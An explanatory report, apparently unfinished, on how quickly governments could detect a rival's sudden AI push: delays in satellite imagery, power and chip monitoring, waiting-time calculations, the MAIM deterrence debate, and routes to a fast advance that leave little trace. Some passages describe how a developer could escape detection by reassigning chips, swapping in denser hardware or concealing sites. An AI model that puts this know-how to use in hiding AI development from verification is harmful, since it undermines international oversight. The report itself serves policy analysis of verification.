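# How quickly monitoring could reveal a change in a rival's AI effort

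## What is being timed: from a change at a rival's project to an alert

Monitoring latency is the time between a real change in a rival's AI effort and a credible alert reaching the observer. The change may be a new hall full of computers, a large delivery of chips, or an order to switch existing machines from serving customers to building a stronger system. The observer is typically a government, and its tools include satellites, heat and electricity measurements, trade records, data from the chips themselves, inspections and spies. Latency matters most against a dash, a concentrated attempt to reach a decisive AI capability within weeks, before rivals can respond. A method that takes two months to detect a change can be used to document a long build-up, but it would detect a six-week dash only after it had ended.

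### The machines, and why a state would watch them

AI systems run on AI chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. Developers install AI chips by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply them with power, cooling and fast connections. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce limits on AI hardware, cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It estimates that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts continuously. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, so a site this size needs cooling equipment large enough to be seen from above.

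The chips are used mainly for training and inference. In training, they process a large body of data and repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its performance. A big training run uses thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a customer or write code, and it requires far less data to pass between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose using this difference by capping the links between groups of chips, which would make large training runs inefficient while keeping inference efficient. Without such a cap, the same chips can switch between training and inference.

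*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the starkest case for early notice. It argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would endanger every other state, and that rivals would therefore sabotage such a project before it succeeded. They could do this only if they knew about it in time. The paper warns that a state could gain a sudden lead through AI that does AI research without human help. It gives the example of 10,000 copies of such a system, each working at 100 times human pace, and suggests that even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of development into a year. At that rate, an observer with a latency of four weeks would be 40 weeks of ordinary progress behind. A government that rejects sabotage would still have reason to want earlier notice, if only to prepare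 its defences.

Whether observers can get such notice is disputed. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that progress may come in spurts too quick for espionage and verification to catch, and that chips and data centres are unreliable proxies for capability. Its example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 and whose developers partly credited better algorithms. Faster measurement would help if observers are measuring the right thing too slowly, but not if they are measuring the wrong thing.

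### Five delays

Latency is the sum of five delays, and each of them can dominate the total.

The first delay is the wait for a signature, a measurable trace of the activity such as heat, power draw, construction or a shipment. This delay can be negative for a new data centre, because builders clear the ground long before anyone switches on a chip. A software change on machines that are already running may leave a faint trace or none.

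The next stage is the wait until a sensor takes a reading. For a satellite, this depends on the revisit interval (the time between two chances to image the same place) and on tasking (the order to take a new image of a chosen place). Waiting for an inspector's visit or a monthly meter reading adds the same kind of delay.

The data must then reach the people who will read them, which once took a long time for satellite images. In August 1968 an American satellite photographed Soviet forces massing on the Czechoslovak border, but the film didn't return to Earth for developing until after the invasion, according to a historian of the programme quoted in The Space Review's *National Reconnaissance Program crisis photography concepts, part 1*. The KH-11 satellite, first launched in December 1976, sent its pictures to a ground station near Washington in near-real time, according to another article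 in The Space Review. Most of this delay has since disappeared for imagery, but official trade statistics are still held until a publication date.

Interpretation is the fourth delay, because someone has to open the image or table and recognise what it means. Satellite engineers usually stop counting before this point. *Measuring System Response Time*, a manual page from Analytical Graphics for orbit-planning software, defines response time as the time from the request for a collection to the end of the data download. A vendor's quoted response time therefore leaves out both the wait for a signature and everything analysts do afterwards.

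The last stage is confirmation, the wait for a second source that turns a suspicion into a credible alert. The first Soviet nuclear test shows how long this can take even when the evidence is physical and distinctive. Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, dates the explosion to 29 August 1949. The radioactive traces set off the American detection system's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. On 9 September the head of the CIA reported abnormal contamination over the North Pacific to President Truman, but nobody could yet say for sure what had caused it, according to Foreign Policy. The intelligence agencies concluded that it was a bomb after more sampling flights, laboratory work and secret talks with the British. Truman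 announced it on 23 September, 25 days after the test.

An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point adds that some senior officials still resisted the conclusion until they saw corroborating material. It says AI is unlikely to offer anything as telling as radioactive dust on a paper filter. That seems right for the capability itself, which leaves nothing like fallout to detect, but less clearly so for the chips and power behind it.

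Since the delays add up, a fast sensor helps little when another step is slow. In May 1998 India tested nuclear weapons at a site that American satellites were watching. One satellite recorded clear evidence of preparations six hours before the blasts, according to a Washington Post report relayed by CBS News in *How Did CIA Miss Nuclear Blasts?*. Earlier images had looked routine, so none of the analysts responsible for India's programme were on duty, and they saw the pictures only when they came to work on Monday, after the explosions. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) summarises the official review, which found that the agencies could collect far more imagery than they could read.

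As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a satellite passes once a day, delivery takes an hour, interpretation two days and confirmation five. The average latency is then about seven and a half days, not counting the wait for a signature to appear. Hourly passes would cut this by less than 12 hours, while halving the confirmation time would cut it by two and a half days.

### How long until a look succeeds

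The wait for a useful reading is the only delay that simple mathematics describes well. A look is an occasion on which a sensor could register the signature. If looks come every T days, each look is certain to detect the signature, and the signature appears at a random moment between two looks, the wait is equally likely to be anything from zero to T days, with a mean of T/2.

Most looks are less certain than that. Cloud may cover the site, or the trace may be too weak to stand out. Let each look succeed with probability p, independently of the others. The observer then needs 1/p looks on average. The first arrives after T/2 on average and each further one costs another T, so the mean wait is

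T/2 + (1/p − 1)T = T(1/p − 1/2).

With a daily look and p = 0.3, this gives 3.33 − 0.5, or about 2.8 days on average, but the delay can be much longer. The chance that n looks all miss the change is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for p = 0.3 is 5.8% after eight looks and 4.0% after nine. An observer who wants 95% confidence of detection must therefore allow for nine looks, which take between eight and nine days.

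| Chance of success per daily look | Mean wait | Looks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 days | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 days | 5 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 days | 9 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 days | 29 |

Improving each look can shorten the wait more than looking more often. Starting from a daily look with p = 0.3, doubling the number of looks cuts the mean wait to 1.4 days, while doubling p to 0.6 cuts it to just under 1.2. But the formula includes only successes. A more sensitive reading may also produce more false alarms (alerts raised when no relevant change has occurred), which lengthen confirmation.

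Real looks depart from these assumptions in ways that mostly hurt the observer. One is uneven spacing. Schnee, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *Alternative Methods of Describing Satellite Revisit Rate*, warn that an average such as "every four hours" can hide large irregularities between places and between passes. If a site gets two passes a day, with gaps of two and 22 hours between them, the average gap is 12 hours, which suggests a mean wait of six. But a change at a random moment will probably fall in the long gap, so the mean wait is actually about ten hours.

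Failed looks also cluster, because an overcast week can spoil every look in it. *Satellite coverage assessment considering cloud cover* (McGrath et al., 2023) gives a way to calculate the expected time between cloud-free images, but only as a long-term average. A rival can also make looks fail by hiding its work. American protests had helped to stop an Indian nuclear test in 1995, and Best notes that they may have taught India what the satellites could detect. In 1998, India took great care to avoid visible preparations. Nine daily looks do not give 95% confidence against such a rival.

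Monitoring can also miss a brief signature entirely. If a signature lasts d days, and d is shorter than T, even a perfect look catches it with probability d/T. A daily pass has a one-in-four chance of recording a six-hour event, and later passes cannot detect the event if that one misses it.

### What the observer is watching, where, and with whose consent

The formulas assume that there is something to register at a place the observer already has in view. Both assumptions can fail.

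Installed stock is the AI chips that a developer or country has in place and powered. Use of compute is what those chips are doing, such as training a model, running experiments or serving customers. Adding to the stock takes deliveries, buildings and electricity, all of which leave traces. A change of use matters so much for a dash because it may take only a command. However, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that training gives a facility's power draw a recognisable rhythm. Scher and Thiergart treat finding the chips and checking how they are used as separate goals with separate tools, and expect the checking to be difficult. Confusing stock with use can also cause false alarms. In a hypothetical case from AI Frontiers, American analysts correctly observe that China is stockpiling chips but wrongly infer a surge towards superintelligence, when the chips are for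 a nationwide cloud service.

Monitoring depends on finding a site as well as watching it. An analyst can order a fresh image of a known site every day, but an undiscovered site has no revisit interval, and T and p apply only after a search has found it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has located facilities holding 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. The other 85% are mostly not secret. Epoch looked only for large sites, and it traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. However, knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after further tracing.

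The evidence that Koopmanschap and Barten assemble supports the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that satellite imagery easily reveals undeclared data centres, but only for big sites that nobody is trying to hide. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner actively conceals them. They concede that their threshold rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for buildings, partly because few firms make the chips and partly because developers may learn to train one model across many scattered sites.

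Monitoring methods also differ in whether they require consent. Unilateral monitoring needs no agreement from the party observed. Arms-control specialists call its technical side national technical means, which *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) defines as state-owned technologies for verifying treaties remotely, such as satellites and radar. Cooperative monitoring relies on something that the observed party, or the maker of its equipment, has agreed to or built in. Examples include inspections and telemetry, the operating data that a chip or server reports automatically. Methods that detect the same type of signature can fall into different categories. A satellite can detect a site's cooling plant without permission, while getting the same site's electricity records requires the utility's help.

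*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) finds that national technical means can detect large AI infrastructure and unusual patterns in energy use or imports, but are weak against software-level violations and determined concealment. Inspections give firmer assurance if states admit the inspectors. In the waiting-time formula, cooperation can make T very short and bring p close to one, but only for the chips it covers, and only if the parties agreed to the arrangement before the dash began.

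## Ways to advance sharply within weeks, and what each would change physically

A developer who wants a sharp advance within weeks can install more chips, assign a larger share of its existing chips to the project, or get more out of each chip. A rough formula shows how these combine. Let N be the number of installed chips, s the share of them working on the project, A the algorithmic efficiency (how much useful training or research each operation yields) and t the time available. The project's total effort is then proportional to

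N × s × A × t.

A dash limits t to a few weeks, so at least one of the other factors has to rise. New buildings and extra chips raise N, moving chips away from customers raises s, and better algorithms raise A. Doubling any factor has the same effect in the formula, but an outsider can notice a rise in N far more easily than a rise in s or A.

The times below are rough, and they assume a developer that already runs large data centres.

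| Route | Time from decision to effect | What an outsider could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Build a new data centre | Months to years | Earthworks, grid connection, cooling plant, deliveries, a new load |
| Add chips to an existing building | Weeks if chips, power and cooling are ready, otherwise months | Deliveries, extra power draw and heat, sometimes extra cooling units |
| Move installed chips from customers to training or research | Hours to days | Perhaps a different power rhythm or worse service for customers, possibly nothing |
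| Improve algorithms on the same chips | Unpredictable to discover, days to weeks to apply | Nothing physical |

### More chips

Even the fastest builders need months to put up a large data centre, so a rival couldn't start and finish one during a dash. Construction matters because it supplies the chips for a later dash. A rival could build openly for two years, for ordinary commercial reasons, and start the dash on the day the data centre is ready. Observers would have known about the capacity long before, but would have had no warning that the rival intended to dash.

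How quickly a developer can fill an existing building depends on what is missing. If the site has spare power, cooling and floor space, and the chips are already in a warehouse, workers only have to bring in the racks, connect them and test them. If the developer has to order new chips or a larger substation, the work would take far longer than a few weeks. By Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio, 20,000 extra H100-equivalents would add about 20 megawatts. That is a large change at a 30-megawatt site but only a tenth of the load at a 200-megawatt site, where hot weather might also increase the power used for cooling.

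Replacing old chips is harder to detect than adding to them. If the new chips perform twice as many operations per watt, a complete replacement doubles the site's computing capacity with no rise in power or heat. Deliveries would be the main trace, and trade records might show the purchase only as part of a stockpile the owner built up long before.

### The same chips, doing other work

Reassigning chips from customers to a project mostly means stopping one set of programs and loading another. The main physical limit is the network, because a developer may serve its customers from many scattered sites that lack the fast links a large training run needs.

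The cap on links that Scher and Thiergart propose would hinder one huge training run more than it would hinder an intelligence recursion, the kind of rapid advance that most worries Hendrycks and colleagues. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines an intelligence recursion as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. A fleet of AI researchers would consist largely of already trained models reading, planning and writing code. This work is inference, which can run on scattered chips much as a commercial service does. The fleet's experiments would still need some training, but many could be small.

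If the chips were busy before the switch, the site's total power draw may barely change. Customers might notice slower answers, tighter usage limits or a postponed product, although a developer could avoid much of this by taking idle capacity first. A government could also requisition chips from other companies, which would raise s across the whole country but disrupt many more customers and involve many more people who might talk.

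Developers can improve their algorithms without requisitioning anything. AI Frontiers mentions new model architectures, ways of learning from less data, and algorithmic advances like those behind DeepSeek's R1. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that a model can improve considerably after its main training. Developers can train it further, or add software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks, though MIRI notes that even they can't fully foresee the gains. The building, the chips and the electricity use may stay the same, so a foreign analyst would have to learn of the advance from people, documents or the model's behaviour.

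### How short a dash could be

Training the largest models has generally taken months, but the length of a run depends on how many chips it gets. Suppose that a run needs 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and that each H100 delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its theoretical peak. On 100,000 chips the run takes

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 145 days. If the developer moves another 200,000 chips over from customers, the run takes 48 days. A new method that halves the required computation would bring it down to 24. To get the same threefold gain from new hardware, the developer would have to install 200,000 chips and find about 200 megawatts to run them. These figures are illustrative and flatter the developer, since large runs lose efficiency as they spread over more chips and the finished model still needs further training and testing. Even so, a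 run that would normally take almost five months could fit into a dash without a single delivery.

A faster run yields only one better model, so the case for a decisive jump depends on a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that improves the next AI systems. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that most frontier AI companies are planning for this, and they quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year or even a month. A decade's research in a month would be a 120-fold speed-up. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks much faster gains are likely within a year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research the way it has already automated mathematics (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He is forecasting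 when research will speed up, not how much a rival could achieve in six weeks.

The parts of research that AI can't hurry limit how much automation speeds up the whole. Suppose AI researchers think and write code 100 times faster than people, but waiting for experiments took up a tenth of the original time and doesn't shrink. A year's work then takes 0.1 + 0.9/100 = 0.109 years, a speed-up of about nine. If the waiting took up 30% of the time, the speed-up is only 3.3. Extra chips shorten the waiting by letting more experiments run at once, so a developer starting an automated research effort would also have a strong reason to move chips from serving customers to research.

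In six weeks, a ninefold speed-up would produce about 55 weeks of ordinary progress, and a 3.3-fold speed-up about 20. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025. From that starting point, the United States would be about 17 months ahead after the ninefold speed-up and nine months ahead after the 3.3-fold one. Neither lead is obviously decisive. Wildeford and Delaney note that a rival might steal the finished model, or harden its nuclear forces well enough to keep a deterrent.

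The speed-up may itself grow, which is what makes people speak of an intelligence explosion. Let the first doubling of research speed take eight weeks, and let each later doubling take a fraction q of the time of the one before. Five doublings, a 32-fold increase in all, then take

8 × (1 + q + q² + q³ + q⁴) weeks.

If the first doubling takes eight weeks and each later one takes q times as long as the one before, five doublings take 40 weeks with q = 1, about 27 with q = 0.8, and 15.5 with q = 0.5. To fit five doublings into six weeks at q = 0.5, the first would have to take about three weeks. If q is above 1, because the easy improvements run out faster than the AI researchers improve, each doubling takes longer than the last and there is no explosion.

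An accelerating process also leaves an observer less time than its total length suggests. In the 15.5-week case, research is running at only four times its original speed after 12 weeks. An observer who can detect only a fourfold or larger speed-up would then have three and a half weeks left to interpret and confirm the evidence.

Published opinions on how long a recursion would take range from minutes to years. AI Frontiers cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes a fast takeoff as taking minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja say that David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI essay, envisions days to weeks, and they reply that most projections are of months to years. Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organisation, doubts there will be a single leap. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects a thousand incremental steps, with AI advancing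 much faster in some fields than in others. He adds that many gains will take years to become usable, because people must validate scientific discoveries and manufacture goods.

All of these are judgements rather than measurements. Mazarr's point about validation and manufacturing applies more to weapons and medicines than to software, where a developer can test an improvement on the machines it already has. A sharp advance within weeks seems most plausible at the end of a longer acceleration, on chips that were already in place, and much less plausible without that earlier acceleration.

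### A deterrent that depends on early notice

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang built a theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), around the fear of such a dash. Each side would hold back from seeking sole control of superintelligence because it would expect the other to sabotage the attempt. The possible attacks escalate from covert interference with training runs to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes, and finally threats to targets unrelated to AI. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the argument by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists strikes on the energy supply that frontier training needs among the possible attacks.

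The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Some critics say that MAIM lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence work, such as reliable retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison misses the point, since MAIM works by pre-emption and doesn't need retaliation. That answers the objection, but it makes timely observation more important. A state can retaliate after the damage is done, while sabotage has to come before the project succeeds. If the dash takes D days and the observer needs R days to prepare and carry out a response, the monitoring latency L must satisfy

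L < D − R.

If responding takes two weeks, an alert must arrive within four weeks of the start of a six-week dash, but it can take more than five months if the dash lasts six months.

### The dispute over observability

According to AI Frontiers, espionage and future AI-assisted verification are unlikely to meet such a deadline. A government that suspects a breakthrough but can't confirm it has to either wait for better evidence or attack based on the evidence it has. If each side fears that the other will attack early, both have a reason to act sooner and on weaker evidence.

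Part of the difficulty, according to Wildeford and Delaney, is recognizing an advance, because AI development has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch. A rival could advance by small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify a response, and even if it worked in the open, a foreign government might be unable to judge how dangerous its systems were. MIRI makes a similar point about automated research, since the help that AI gives researchers is likely to increase smoothly. This makes latency hard to measure, because it is counted from the date of a real change, and a gradual shift from assisted to autonomous research may have no such date.

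MIRI worries most about the "breakout" distance, its term for the gap between acceptable use of a system and its conversion into a decisive advantage. Software that writes programs for a company could soon be designing its own successor on the same chips. MIRI concludes that a red line at this point requires better monitoring and faster responses than seem practically attainable.

Mazarr, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued in RAND's criticism that neither side could easily tell when a rival's work had become critically dangerous. They foresee this uncertainty leading to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in a passage that Mazarr quotes in his later essay. Mazarr would replace threats of attack with mutual promises of restraint, better intelligence and greater resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also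 relies on making the AI industry more resilient. These proposals would make a state less dependent on early warning, but Mazarr's includes concealing and dispersing AI infrastructure. If both sides did that, each would find it harder to get the intelligence his plan also calls for.

Hendrycks disputes the pace that these critics fear. In a post that MIRI quotes, he wrote that a recursion "would likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage". Most of his later defence of MAIM rests on other arguments. He and Khoja argued that poor visibility would endanger any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and might push states into attacking even earlier if they had no agreed ladder of responses. They also argue that a red line need not be precise, because a threat can deter even if the rival doesn't know exactly what would trigger it, and governments can clarify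 the line over time through talks.

The claim that a recursion would be discernible is less certain than the claim that it would take months. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier data centres are so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground, out of reach of conventional attack, and that security at most AI laboratories is lax enough for a capable state to obtain their information. But a data centre's size and heat reveal little about a change in how its chips are used. A spy could learn of such a change quickly, but only while security stays lax. In a reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, a commenter defending MAIM accepts that limited visibility makes it less stable than nuclear deterrence. They argue that this will eventually be a problem but isn't yet, because security is weak and there are few frontier data centres.

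Both sides think more transparency might help, but MIRI says the original proposal is circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, yet they need something like inspections to know when the threat applies. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to begin with each state's own intelligence and develop into shared verification. This solves the problem only if states can already use their own intelligence to detect something worth making a threat about.

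Chips and buildings are the most likely candidates for an earlier red line, and MIRI would draw it at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that transparency could support earlier red lines if a recursion proved too quick. Observers would then watch activities that take months and leave large traces. MIRI accepts that this would mean forestalling advanced AI altogether and giving up some of its benefits for a time. States would also have to draw the line before a rival had enough chips for a sharp advance, because the rival could then reassign its chips to the project or improve its algorithms without crossing the line.

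## How long it takes to get and read a satellite image

A red line at large data centres would depend heavily on satellite images. At least one commercial operator now offers to photograph a known site about once every daylight hour and deliver each picture about an hour later. The wait is often much longer because clouds hide the site, analysts run out of time or a government asks the operator to withhold the pictures.

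### One image, from request to report

An analyst who wants a new picture of a data centre starts by ordering one from a satellite operator. The order joins a queue because a satellite with a narrow view can photograph only some of the places it passes over. A government with a priority contract may hardly wait, while other customers can lose their place completely. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available imaging time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country at high resolution, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review.

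The satellite must then pass over the site in daylight. BlackSky, an American operator, offers up to 15 images a day of one place between dawn and dusk, according to *Smartflow* (2025), a paper on software for processing such images. Spread evenly over 12 hours of daylight, 15 images would be about 50 minutes apart, with a 12-hour gap overnight. The next image after a change at a random moment would come 3.2 hours later on average, four times as long as if the 15 images were spread evenly over 24 hours.

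The satellite sends the picture down to a ground station, where software corrects distortions, matches the image to map coordinates and passes it to the customer. BlackSky's *Gen-3* page advertises delivery from its newest satellites "in as little as 60 minutes after collection". SATPALDA, a reseller, quotes 90 minutes for BlackSky's older ones. Both figures come from sellers, and BlackSky's is a best case. A customer's account is a better guide to ordinary service. The news agency AFP normally gets images from Planet Labs, another American operator, within hours of the satellite's pass, according to its article *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (2026).

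If the sky is clear, the order has priority and an analyst is waiting, the whole sequence could take three or four hours: an hour for the pass, 60 to 90 minutes for delivery, and perhaps an hour to compare the picture with earlier ones and write a short report. Even a dash lasting only a few weeks would leave time for many such images. But the analyst has to know where to look and have a reason to order the image.

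### Sharp images and frequent ones

An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. A camera records a limited number of pixels, so the sharper its images are, the narrower the strip it can cover. Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites whose images are free, photographs a strip 290 km wide at 10 metres per pixel, or 29,000 pixels across. At 0.3 metres per pixel, the same number of pixels would span less than 9 km, and the satellites would need more than 30 times as many passes to cover a country. Operators of the sharpest satellites therefore mostly photograph what customers order.

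| Fleet | Resolution | Time between images of one place |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 (optical, free) | 10 m | 5 days at the equator, 2–3 days at mid-latitudes |
| Sentinel-1 (radar, free) | 10 m | 6 days |
| Planet's daily coverage (optical) | 3–5 m | 1 day |
| Vantor's WorldView satellites (optical) | 0.3–0.5 m | 1–6 months, less if someone orders more |
| BlackSky (optical) | 0.35–0.8 m | Up to 15 images a day in daylight, as advertised |
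| Jilin-1 (optical, Chinese) | Below 1 m at best | 10 minutes, as a stated aim |

*Semi-supervised learning for marine anomaly detection on board satellites* (2025) gives the Sentinel-2 intervals, assuming a cloudless sky. The intervals for Planet and Vantor, the American company formerly called Maxar, come from *Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity* (Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues, 2023), which describes an American intelligence programme for spotting construction from space. WorldView's long interval is probably due more to a lack of orders than to the satellites' orbits, since few customers pay for repeated pictures of an empty field. Airbus, the main European seller of sharp images, charges in the low hundreds of dollars per image, according to CJR. At $200 each, daily pictures of 100 sites would cost $7.3 million a year, which is little for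 a government but a lot for a research group.

The best figures in a brochure may not apply to the same satellites. BlackSky's page advertises both hourly revisits and 35-centimetre images, but the company launched only its fourth satellite capable of such images in March 2026, according to EDR Magazine's *BlackSky fourth Gen-3 satellite achieves on-orbit first light operations within hours* (2026). SATPALDA attributes the 15 daily images to the older satellites, whose resolution is 80 centimetres. In spring 2026, a customer probably couldn't get the sharpest images at the highest frequency.

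The programme that Goldberg and colleagues describe also gives a rough idea of how many images are usable. Its staff labelled images of construction sites from Sentinel-2, WorldView and the American Landsat 8. At their nominal revisit intervals, these satellites together should have taken about 125 to 220 images of a site in two years, the average length of a project. The median site had 35 labelled images, about one every three weeks. Cloud may not explain the whole shortfall, because the staff may have skipped some usable images.

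Analysts can partly avoid the trade-off by pairing sharp images with coarse ones. Mike Dahm, a former American naval intelligence officer, describes the method in *How Chinese satellites have boosted Iran's war effort* (Hindustan Times, reprinted from The Economist). One sharp photograph shows which aircraft are at a base, and cheaper, coarser images then show them coming and going. At a data centre, a sharp image could identify the cooling units, and daily coarse images could track construction of the next hall.

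Wide coverage also builds an archive. Planet and Sentinel-2 photograph places that nobody has asked about, so an analyst who learns of a site late can go back and date the first earthworks, often to within days. The archive makes the site's timeline more accurate, but it doesn't help the analyst learn of the site sooner.

### Cloud, darkness and radar

NASA's MODIS instruments have measured average cloud cover over land at about 55%. If that is the chance that an optical look fails, then p = 0.45 in the waiting-time formula, T(1/p − 1/2). If only one look in five succeeds at a cloudier site, then p = 0.2.

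Radar satellites can take images through cloud and at night because they send out microwave pulses and record the echoes. *Deep Learning for Satellite Image Time Series Analysis* (2024) gives a revisit time of six days for the two European Sentinel-1 radar satellites. ICEYE of Finland and the American companies Capella and Umbra sell much sharper radar images to order. The mean waits below assume that radar detects the change at every look and that one day's weather doesn't affect the next day's.

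| Images used | Average land, p = 0.45 | Cloudy site, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, every 5 days | 8.6 days | 22.5 days |
| Planet, every day | 1.7 days | 4.5 days |
| Sentinel-1 radar, every 6 days | 3.0 days | 3.0 days |
| Planet and Sentinel-1 together | 1.3 days | 2.0 days |

At the cloudy site, a free radar image every six days would reveal a change sooner, on average, than a daily optical one. The difference is greater for an observer who wants 95% confidence of seeing the change. That would take 14 days with Planet's daily optical images alone, but at most six days with the radar. A daily radar image from a commercial operator would cut the mean wait to half a day.

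Assuming perfect detection is reasonable for a large new building but optimistic for subtler changes. Harner, Groener and Pritt (2020), in *Detecting the Presence of Vehicles and Equipment in SAR Imagery*, tried to measure activity at chosen sites from Sentinel-1 images too coarse to show individual vehicles clearly. They trained software to recognise the texture that vehicles and equipment give to an image. This texture can indicate that people are working at a site, but not what they are building. They also had an image only every 12 days, which doubles the mean wait to six days.

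### Jilin-1 and the satellites that governments own

Jilin-1, the largest Chinese constellation, has more than 100 satellites, and its operator, Chang Guang Satellite Technology, plans to be able to photograph any spot on Earth every ten minutes. The company aims to have launched 300 satellites for it by 2027, according to Chinese media cited by The Wire China. At a ten-minute interval, the wait for a pass would average five minutes by day, so delivering and reading the image would take up nearly all the time. The constellation can't yet photograph places that often. Aravind Ravichandran, who runs the market research firm TerraWatch Space, says only that Jilin-1 appears to lead its American commercial rivals in how often it can revisit a place, Hindustan Times reports.

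The distinction between commercial and official satellites hardly matters for China's government, because the state owns 28% of Chang Guang and the company has close ties to the Chinese armed forces. China also launched a military satellite in 2023 that watches the Indo-Pacific from about 36,000 km up. A satellite at that height can match the Earth's rotation and stay over the same region, so there is no wait between passes. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated its resolution at 2.5 metres, which is enough to follow car-sized objects and more than enough to notice a new data hall.

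The American government publishes much less about its satellites than commercial operators do about theirs. The resolution, revisit intervals and tasking priorities of the satellites that followed the KH-11 are secret. Since the government can also buy commercial images, the commercial operators' figures are a reasonable minimum for what it can collect. They are little help in estimating how quickly its analysts read the images, the step that failed in India in 1998.

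### Reading the images

More frequent images help only if someone has time to look at them. Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes to compare a new image with the last one and does this for seven hours a day. The analyst could check 42 images a day, enough to follow 42 sites daily or 210 sites once every working week. If BlackSky supplied 15 images a day of each site, the same analyst could keep up with fewer than three sites.

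Automated change detection is meant to do the initial sorting of images. The largest public effort is the SMART programme, which Goldberg and colleagues describe. It is run by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community. SMART's first task was to find heavy construction on sites larger than 8,000 square metres, a little more than a football pitch. Software had to find each site, recognise whether builders were preparing the ground or putting up structures, and estimate when they would finish.

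*GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (Crall, Greenwell and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the systems that took part. The system first merges each satellite type's images from a whole year into one, which removes passing clouds and seasonal changes, and searches wide areas at a resolution of 10 metres. It then examines each candidate site at 2 metres, using every available WorldView image but only the least cloudy Sentinel-2 image of each month, and dates the phases of construction.

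That design suits a search through almost eight years of old images, which was the test IARPA set. It would be a poor source of alerts, because the evidence for a site cleared in March would not be complete until the end of the year. A version that compared each new image with the last would be quicker, but clouds, shadows and seasonal changes would cause more errors. If a site takes two years to build, the slower version may still find it before the chips arrive.

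Published error rates are scarce. Goldberg and colleagues define three useful measures: the share of real projects found, the number of false alarms per unit of area, and the error in estimated dates. They leave the scores to a later paper. Crall and colleagues report that their combined score for missed sites and false alarms improved over 18 months, including in regions that IARPA had kept hidden from them. An analyst can't tell from an improving score how many alerts to expect or how many will be wrong.

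The images are part of the difficulty. IARPA wanted to divide construction into finer stages, but its staff couldn't reliably tell them apart in the available images, so it settled for four. Early results suggested that software struggled to recognise even those four, or to predict when a project would end.

BlackSky has made the boldest public claim about automated search. Its software detected more than two million changes at 120,000 sites over five years of images, "with a high degree of accuracy", according to a company statement in Intelligence Community News' *BlackSky wins IARPA SMART contract*. That is about 1,100 changes a day. If each check takes ten minutes, 26 analysts could check them all, while checking a daily image of every site would take nearly 2,900. The software could therefore save analysts a great deal of time, but the statement doesn't give the number of real changes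 it missed. IARPA's Jack Cooper is more cautious, expecting that automated search will never be perfect but could free analysts for harder work.

### When a government sets the delay

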